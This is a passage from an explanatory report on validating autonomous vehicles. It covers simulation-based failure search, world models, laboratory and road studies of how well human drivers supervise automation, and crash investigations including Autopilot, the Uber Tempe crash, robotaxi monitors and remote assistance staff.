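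Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) were the first to try the method on a commercial driving system, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. The system controlled a simulated truck as another vehicle cut in, and the testers added errors to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle was. With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. This shows only that the collision rate was probably below 0.15%. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 95% of its 300 test runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors it used were far more likely to occur. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine collisions. Warner and colleagues blame its planning software for the other five.

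This is good evidence that a search can find failures that random testing misses. It doesn't show how often such trucks would crash, because the errors came from a specification of the worst acceptable sensor rather than measurements of a real one. Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks, funded the work and employed three of its authors.

At the speed and price of the experiment's runs, 100 million random runs would take one processor about 150 years and cost about $1.6 million. A large company could afford that for one maneuver, but hardly for hundreds of maneuvers every time it updates its software.

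### Traffic trained to cause crashes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) combines a learned search with importance sampling. The simulated cars normally behave like recorded human drivers, but a neural network chooses moments for one of them to do something dangerous. Almost nothing in ordinary driving helps such a network learn, so the team discarded more than 99% of the time steps and trained it on the rest. On a simulated two-lane highway, measuring a car's crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs with random traffic and about 91,000 with the trained traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer.

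Feng and colleagues then drove a real car running Autoware on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, at least 100,000 times fewer than they calculated random traffic would need. But they validated the method against their own random simulation, not crashes on the road. They varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left out conditions such as the weather.

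Several of the same researchers later worked on *TeraSim* (2025), a simulator that generates traffic for whole trips. Liu and colleagues report that its simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. When they put Autoware into this traffic and made the other drivers more dangerous, they estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles in normal conditions, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. They also found that it stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

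The roundabout fault counts in favor of testing, because nobody had listed it beforehand. But Autoware is an easy case, since by the formula above, about 33,000 miles of random traffic would be enough to measure its crash rate to within 10%. A car that already crashes less often than people do is harder to test. The match with Michigan's crash data is also limited evidence, because those crashes were between human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

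### Simulators that are learned too

In older simulators, engineers program the roads, vehicles and physics. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes change and generates new ones as video or sensor data. Waymo (2026) announced a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can use it to rerun a recorded drive with the car behaving differently, or to request scenes its fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) generates video from several cameras at once, and engineers can specify the car's motion, the other road users, the surroundings and the road layout. Wayve claims that tests in GAIA-2's successor, GAIA-3, closely mirror real driving results, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo's announcement includes no comparison with real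 drives.

World models partly answer the objection that designers can test only what they think of, but using them means judging one opaque system with another. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that world models learn mostly from recordings of what drivers did. If the car under test does something drivers rarely do, the model will have learned from few examples of it, and there may be no real recording to check its prediction against.

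Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a world model:

- **Level 0:** The scenes look realistic and stay stable.
- **Level 1:** The scenes respond to what the car does.
- **Level 2:** The developer has stated the conditions and length of time for which those responses are valid, and the simulator rejects tests outside them.
- **Level 3:** Testers can tell whether the simulator or the car caused a failure.
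- **Level 4:** Within the stated conditions, good results in simulation predict good results in reality.

A test result would count as full evidence of safety only at Level 4. The team measured some of the lower levels for two open research models, using 400 short clips.

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual difference from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Scene followed the commanded maneuver | 33% | 54% |
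| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest time tested with an average error within half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video was more realistic, but Epona's matched its instructions more often. Both models simulated starting and stopping poorly, which is a serious weakness in a simulator for testing whether a car brakes in time. Waymo's and Wayve's models may be much better, but outsiders can't run these checks on them.

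A company may also train its driving network in the same world model it uses for testing. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in that model may learn to drive too fast on wet roads and still score well when tested in it. A separate simulator, built from different data, would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

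### Comparing simulation with reality

The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. Manufacturers usually decide what the simulator is for, run the same maneuvers in simulation and on a track, and check whether the differences are small enough for that purpose. A simulator that predicts braking distances well may still be useless for testing how glare affects a camera.

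Other road users are especially hard to simulate. A simulator can replay recorded traffic as long as the car under test drives exactly as the recorded car did. If it brakes earlier, the replayed car behind may run into it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether simulated road users respond sensibly when the car departs from the recording. The scoring can also be wrong. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an analysis which found that the CARLA Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, counts many failures that were not the tested car's fault and misses some kinds of accident.

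*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) is one of the more direct comparisons of a world model with reality. It tested several control programs for robots that handle objects, using the same tasks in a world model and in a laboratory. The results correlated strongly across all four tasks, although the programs scored slightly higher in simulation. A developer could use such a simulator to choose the better of two programs. But the starting positions came from the range used to train the simulator, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare situations.

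A simulator's predictions are hardest to check for rare failures, because testers have to compare simulated failures with real ones. They cannot confirm a simulated failure rate of one in a million without doing all the real testing that the simulator was supposed to replace. They can check parts of the simulation separately, such as the brakes, the sensor noise and the behavior of other drivers, but then they have to assume that the combination leaves out nothing important.

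### Failures outside the simulation

A search can combine events in ways no designer imagined, but it can only use what the simulator contains. Warner and colleagues changed only the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, so their search could not find cases where the truck failed to detect that vehicle.

The Cruise accident of October 2023 would have been hard to find in advance for a similar reason. The car stopped and then dragged the pedestrian, so engineers would have missed the dragging if their simulation ended at the first collision. They would have needed a simulation that continued and correctly represented what the sensors detect when somebody is under the car. Likewise, engineers who simulate one car at a time won't discover that a power cut can make hundreds of cars request remote help at once.

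Developers can add such events to their tests afterwards, and a world model may help them do it quickly. Zhang and colleagues still expect even strong tests to miss some rare conditions. They want regulators to decide how much real-world testing a system needs, no matter how well it does in simulation, and to keep collecting incident reports once it is in use.

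## How well people detect failures in controlled experiments

Tests and simulation miss some failures, so a supervised car needs a person to catch the rest. Experimenters can measure how well people do this by making a car or a simulator fail on purpose. The results depend heavily on whether the car signals the driver to take over or the driver has to notice the failure without a warning.

### Why watching is harder than doing

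During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines on long patrols. The psychologist Norman Mackworth described an experiment on the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step a second. They had to respond whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that.

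Lisanne Bainbridge, another psychologist, applied this to industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to check the machine's work. That person must watch for rare events, which people do badly, and take over in emergencies, when they are out of practice. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes a decision because it can process more information than a person can, the person cannot check the decision in time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. This problem matters for opaque systems, but it applies less to driving than to a chemical plant, because a driver can see when the car is heading for a wall.

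In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how an automatic system's reliability affects people's ability to detect its failures. In 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They had to step in when it missed one. For one group, the system always caught the same share of faults. For the other, it alternated every ten minutes between catching 14 of 16 faults and catching 9 of 16. The first group detected about 33% of the system's failures, and the second about 82%. In another experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they detected nearly all the failures whether the system's reliability was constant or varied.

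So people seem to miss failures partly because they turn their attention to other things when the automation performs steadily. A driver with no other task may therefore miss fewer, but even in the better setting in this experiment, people missed one fault in eight, far more than would be acceptable in a car. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments from fields including aviation and process control. It found that with more automation, people did better at routine work but worse when the automation failed.

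### When the car asks for a takeover

A takeover request tells the driver that something is wrong, so experimenters mostly measure how long the driver takes to steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds (standard deviation 1.45 seconds), and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 34 of the conditions, drivers got no request and had to respond to the hazard itself.

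The most reliable comparisons come from experiments that changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

| Comparison within an experiment | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
| A longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
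| The second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| A request with sound, compared with a visual one (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |

The time budget is the time between the request and the moment when the car would crash or reach the limit of what it can handle. Drivers with a longer budget respond later because they have time to check the mirrors and adjust their position first, so Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a short takeover time as a goal in itself. They found no consistent effect of age.

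In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give a driver to take control. Takeovers improve as this time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse again if it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may then treat an early request as a false alarm. The review therefore recommends that the car adapt the budget to the driver and the situation, setting it to a predicted takeover time plus a buffer.

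An average is a poor basis for choosing that buffer, because a few people take much longer than the rest. In one experiment the review cites, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for reaction times, about 1 driver in 12 would take more than seven seconds and 1 in 80 more than ten. The situation was not urgent, so some of them would probably have responded faster in an emergency. But Zhang and colleagues point out that published averages exclude drivers who never respond, which makes those averages too low.

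### Speed and quality of control

The longer a driver takes to respond, the harder they must brake. Suppose a car traveling at 100 km/h (62 mph) requests a takeover seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle 194 m ahead. A driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds has about 119 m left and can stop by braking at a third of the acceleration of gravity (0.33 g). A driver who takes five seconds has 56 m left and must brake at about 0.7 g, which is close to the limit on a dry road.

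Takeover time measures when a driver first acts, but not whether the response is safe. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves without looking may be in more danger than one who brakes smoothly after three. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload sometimes responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering too hard.

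Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) examined the speed and quality of takeovers separately in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times while doing memory tasks of varying difficulty, with seven seconds to avoid a collision scene. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what the drivers felt able to do and what the task demanded. A warning that gets a driver's attention may therefore speed up the response without helping the driver change lanes better in traffic.

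The type of hazard also affects how drivers take over. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared takeovers for a moving pedestrian and for a crash scene blocking the road. Drivers' maneuvers were longer and more variable with the pedestrian. A pedestrian may stop, run or turn back, so the driver has to keep revising the plan. Conversation and memory tasks affected drivers' control of the car less than the type of hazard did.

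A driver monitoring system cannot easily tell beforehand which drivers will take over well. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that eyes on the road and hands on the wheel are only weakly related to a safe takeover. Its model estimates a driver's perception errors, sensitivity to approaching objects and reaction delay from the first movements of the wheel and pedals. In an experiment with 41 people, the model predicted hazardous takeovers earlier than a version that did not adapt to the driver. A car could use such predictions to correct a bad takeover, but the correction would rely on the automated system just when it had asked the driver to take over.

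### Drivers who watched the hazard and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested how well people supervise a real car that makes no takeover request. Their 106 participants all worked for Volvo Cars, though not on automated driving. Each spent 30 minutes in the driver's seat of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track near Gothenburg, Sweden, with a backup driver behind them. The car steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The researchers had designed the car to drive almost perfectly until the final event.

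The car in front then swerved around an object in the lane, either a balloon shaped like a car or a full garbage bag. This left the participant about three seconds, or 60 m, to react. The object had been visible earlier, from a bend about 11 seconds away, before the car in front hid it again.

In the first experiment, 30 people received short instructions to supervise the car and no reminders to watch the road. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at some point, one for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked by itself this time, so nobody crashed, but only one person had started steering before the car braked.

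The other two experiments removed the automatic braking and added safeguards. All 76 participants got a warning if they looked away too long. In the second experiment, 16 people read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their responsibility for safety. In the third, 60 people had classroom training about a week beforehand, with videos of what to do, and the researchers told them explicitly that the car would not brake for some obstacles. Half of this group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

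| Preparation | Hands on the wheel | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Optional | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom training | Optional | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Optional | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Required | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Required | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 19% to 39%. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but held back, believing the car would avoid it.

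In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers. Of the 21 who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who said they had highly trusted the car to handle the situation. The 26 drivers with low trust reacted to the object at about the same time as the high-trust drivers, but they typically started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.1 seconds for the high-trust group. The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so the crash may have affected some of the answers. Still, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

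This is the strongest experimental evidence against relying on a supervisor, because it shows that drivers can watch the road and still fail to act. A camera checking the drivers' eyes would have found nothing wrong with almost any of them in the last two seconds. The researchers also knew which objects the car would ignore and could tell the drivers in advance. Developers of an end-to-end network cannot give such a warning when they cannot predict its mistakes.

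The 28% applies to one sudden hazard, so it is not a general miss rate for calculating how often a car and its supervisor fail together. The experiments also had no group that drove the same route by hand, so they do not show how many people would have hit the object if they had been driving themselves. Some participants remarked that hitting it in a controlled test was probably not dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had deliberately done nothing. These participants might have behaved differently on a public road.

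Other experiments do compare supervision with ordinary driving. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers supervising the car made their first relevant maneuver later than when they drove by hand, and were closer to a collision by then. Most drivers anticipated hazards when driving by hand, but when the car was driving, they reacted only after the hazard occurred. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another experiment in which the car in front braked and adaptive cruise control failed without warning. Drivers using it braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. The first group was apparently waiting for the system to respond.

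### Displays of what the car sees and plans

If drivers fail to act because they expect the car to, a display that reveals the car's mistake might help. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. One display drew colored boxes around the objects the car had detected. Another showed the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds and its stopping distance. A third combined the two, and a control group had no display. Each group had 12 drivers, half in daylight and half at night.

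Each driver faced six silent failures, such as the car failing to respond to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. A driver could detect that failure from the display only by noticing that the pedestrian had no box or that the planned path ran through them.

Drivers took over in about 85% of the 218 events for which the study reports an outcome. This rate did not differ by a statistically significant amount between displays. Darkness and hidden hazards mattered much more. After allowing for other factors, the odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times lower at night (95% interval 6 to 40) and 9 times higher when the hazard was in plain view. Drivers also took over about 0.6 seconds later at night.

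The displays did change what drivers thought. Drivers who saw boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale than the control group did. The planned path raised trust in the car by about 16 points, and the combined display by 21, on a scale where ratings ran from 0 to 91. Wang and colleagues used a path analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. All three displays were associated with greater awareness, and greater awareness with more successful takeovers. The standardized effects through awareness were small, at 0.18 for the boxes, 0.14 for the path and 0.10 for both together.

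These indirect effects are weaker evidence than a direct improvement would have been. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, and avoiding a pedestrian may itself have made them feel more aware. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. The rise in trust is concerning because the car these drivers were supervising had failed six times in one session, and in the Volvo experiments every driver who crashed had trusted the car.

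In an end-to-end system, a box around a pedestrian also doesn't guarantee that the car will stop, because the planned path may not depend on the boxes.

### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all this research uses simulators, because it would be unethical to make a car fail in front of a real pedestrian. Of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, only five used a real car. They trust simulators more to show the direction of an effect than its size in seconds. Holding a phone probably delays takeovers on the road too, but the delay may not be 1.33 seconds.

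People in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, which may make them slower to act, but they also expect something to happen, which makes them faster. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and practice shortens takeover times. In the Delft experiment with 57 drivers, the takeover request came within a minute of the start of each session. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), each trial included only 15 seconds of driving. A car that fails once every 100,000 miles would fail about once in 3,300 hours at an average of 30 mph. No laboratory can keep people waiting that long, so experiments probably understate how far attention declines with a very reliable system.

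Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. But manufacturers' test drivers are usually trained and alert to faults, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary owner would take over.

### Which aids help

Attention reminders get people to look at the road. In the Volvo experiments, the typical share of a driver's glances away from the road that lasted more than two seconds was 11.3% without reminders and 7.0% with reminders and fuller instructions. Glances of more than eight seconds disappeared. Reminders can't correct a driver's belief that the car will act, but they may help identify drivers at risk. Pipkorn and colleagues report that slow responses to reminders were among the signs associated with a later crash, and that 70%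 of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the drive.

The evidence on keeping hands on the wheel is less clear. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 trained drivers who didn't have to. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a reduction of 15 percentage points in the crash rate. In a different experiment cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers responded better when the car drifted out of its lane without warning if it required them to hold the wheel after they had ignored visual reminders. Holding the wheel may help more when the car steers wrongly than when it fails to avoid something, because a driver can feel the wheel turn.

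Of all the aids, a clear takeover request has the best support, but the car can make one only if it detects the problem.

Practice helps people respond to a failure they have met before. Drivers responded one second faster at their second takeover, which is among the largest effects that Zhang and colleagues found, and they recommend preparing and training drivers over designing new kinds of alert. But practice with one failure may not prepare people for another. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did not correct the drift, and five hit the bag. A driver who has practiced on a few known failures could be just as unprepared for a new one from an opaque network.

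The oldest experiments support shorter shifts. Mackworth found that the performance of volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not decline as the others' did. A company could apply this by putting two safety drivers in each car and having them swap. The owner of a supervised car usually has nobody to swap with, but the car could hand the driving back for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried the equivalent in a flight simulator in 1996. Participants who did the automated task by hand for ten minutes mid-session were better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards.

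## How well people supervise on public roads

Researchers can observe drivers on public roads for weeks or months, much longer than in a simulator. But they can't deliberately make the car fail, so they have to wait for failures, and they usually learn only of those that end in a takeover or a crash.

### Takeovers in everyday driving

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected video and vehicle data from 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using driver assistance. The carmaker's own system was driving in about two-thirds of the recordings, and openpilot, an open-source system that owners install themselves, was driving in the rest. They set aside the takeovers in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206.

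In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 79% of the cases, this time fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. About three-quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds.

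The time to collision can fall even while a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. If the gap is s and the car is closing at speed c, the time to collision is s/c, and it rises only when the car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than c²/s. For a 30 m gap closing at 10 m/s, that is 3.3 m/s². Slowing at half that rate would just prevent a crash, but the time to collision would fall throughout. The result does show that drivers often take over with little margin left, so the number of takeovers is a poor measure of how safe those takeovers were.

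Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers and found that in 323, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible in the video, but in the recorded data it was missing, appeared late or didn't match the video. These may be silent failures that the driver caught, but the recordings don't include the factory systems' internal data, so they can't show what those systems had detected.

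These drivers volunteered their recordings, and many had installed extra equipment, so they may be more attentive than the average owner. The collection also contains only takeovers, so a driver who never reacted would not appear in it.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports on a month of driving by 14 people who had never used driver assistance before. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent each of them a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention only through a sensor that registered small turns of the steering wheel.

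IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders over about 12,000 miles, or one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Only 72 escalated to stronger warnings. Sixteen of those ended with the car slowing down and locking the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, and one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

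Between the first week and the fourth, escalated warnings per mile fell by 64%, but first reminders rose by 26%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car responded. Around the reminders, they spent more time looking away and doing other things than they had at the start. A company that counted only escalated warnings would therefore have seen an improvement while attention got worse. Mueller and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that people learned so quickly, because it suggests that better safeguards could teach better habits.

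The same partners studied 29 people driving a Volvo S90 for a month. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the assistance on than when driving by hand. In the group with the newest software, drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time. The sample was small and the software changed between groups, but the results are consistent with the Tesla results.

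How a system responds to steering may also matter. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars let them steer without switching the system off were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep driving hands-free when the road became stressful. The survey recorded what owners said they would do rather than how they drove, and the difference may partly reflect the kinds of people who buy each car.

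Distraction would matter less if partial automation prevented enough crashes to make up for it. In 2024, IIHS and an affiliated institute published comparisons of Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation, and found little evidence that the technology prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is close, has a much better record of preventing them.

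### What drivers did before Autopilot crashes

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half because the data were inadequate, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and these collisions killed 14 people.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes.

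| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A car traveling at 70 mph covers 156 m in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 g stops in about 118 m. So someone watching the road could probably have stopped in more than half of these crashes. But NHTSA could determine the driver's response in 135 crashes, and in 82% of those the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

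These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. At an earlier stage of the investigation, Fortune (2022) reported that many had their hands on the wheel. This fits the Volvo test-track experiments, in which drivers held the wheel and still hit an object. But NHTSA usually could not tell whether a driver was looking away or was watching and expecting the car to act.

Another 111 crashes happened after the driver apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident. Turning the wheel disabled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened within five seconds of the automatic steering switching off. A driver who nudges the wheel to satisfy an attention check can switch it off the same way.

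NHTSA called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did much of the driving. Newer systems watch the driver with a camera, but that does not solve the problem either. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US crash investigator, covers two crashes in 2024 in which Fords using the hands-free BlueCruise system struck stationary vehicles, killing three people. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight* quotes the board's finding that neither driver nor system braked or steered in the moments before impact. The board found that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes, but it also listed drunk driving among the safety issues, so supervision was not the only problem.

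### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot. It agreed that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. It sent the cars a software update meant to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer when Autopilot was on.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened another into whether the recall update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars. Tesla had said that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part. NHTSA also ran tests with the cabin camera covered and found no difference between when warnings began before the update and after it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The 20 crashes alone do not show that the update failed, because nobody outside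 Tesla knows how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot.

Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how attentive drivers were after the update. The same month, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) says this steered owners towards a Full Self-Driving subscription.

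In October 2025, NHTSA also opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, covering 2.9 million cars, after several crashes and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. CGTN (2026) reported that in March 2026 the agency moved a separate investigation of the system, covering about 3.2 million cars, to the stage that usually comes before a recall.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best-documented failure of supervision involved a paid safety driver, someone whose only job in the car is to supervise it. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

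| Seconds before impact | What the software registered or did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
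| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | It placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | It recognized that a collision was imminent but held back its response for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | It began to slow the car and sounded an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering switched it off | Turned the wheel |

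Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of Herzberg's movement, so it never detected that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The operator knew none of this, and no alert sounded during the five seconds while the software kept reclassifying her, so this was a silent failure until almost the moment of impact.

At 44 mph, a driver needs about 57 m to react and stop on a dry road, a distance the car covers in about three seconds at that speed. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show, and the safety board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact.

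Uber had taken away several things that might have helped. It had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It also disabled the Volvo's factory collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the factory system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. Uber had added the one-second delay to its own system to avoid braking for false alarms, and it relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. A camera filmed the operator, but Uber rarely checked the recordings.

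The New York Times reported days after the crash that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to travel 13 miles between interventions. The usual explanation for inattention, that people stop watching a machine that hardly ever fails, therefore doesn't fit this case well. An operator can apparently grow inattentive even when the car needs frequent help, perhaps because most of that help is not urgent.

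### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor, and it reported several crashes to NHTSA in the first few months. It later began to remove the monitors, and Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) records that unsupervised rides began in Dallas and Houston in April.

The public data don't allow a comparison of crash rates before and after monitors were removed, which could show how much the monitors had contributed to safety. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles driven with and without a monitor. Tesla claims that its cars drove 380,000 unsupervised miles without a notable incident, but it doesn't say what counts as notable, and the distance is too short to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. If Tesla removed the monitors first where its cars drove best,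 the crash rate could be lower without monitors even if they had been preventing crashes.

Some cars now leave a human monitor little to do. Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA began examining its safety certification the same day. In October, the agency opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. A human monitor could notice such speeding on the first trip, even though it might never show up in crash statistics.

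### Delays and errors by remote staff

A self-driving car contacts remote staff when it needs guidance, so they don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours. How often cars do this varies widely. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that the company had about 1.5 workers for each car. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that it had around 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

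One person can serve that many cars only if the requests are short and spread out. Suppose 500 cars request help at the same moment and each request takes a minute to answer. With 70 people answering, the last car waits about seven minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. (The 500 cars and the one minute are invented.) Something similar happened during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, by the company's count.

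Remote staff also make mistakes. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco entered a junction on a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction, and a moped rider braked for it and fell. The light was visible to the car's cameras, so the software might have handled the situation correctly alone. Companies publish very little about how long cars usually wait for help or how often remote staff make mistakes, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate for the staff.

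### Misses without the catches

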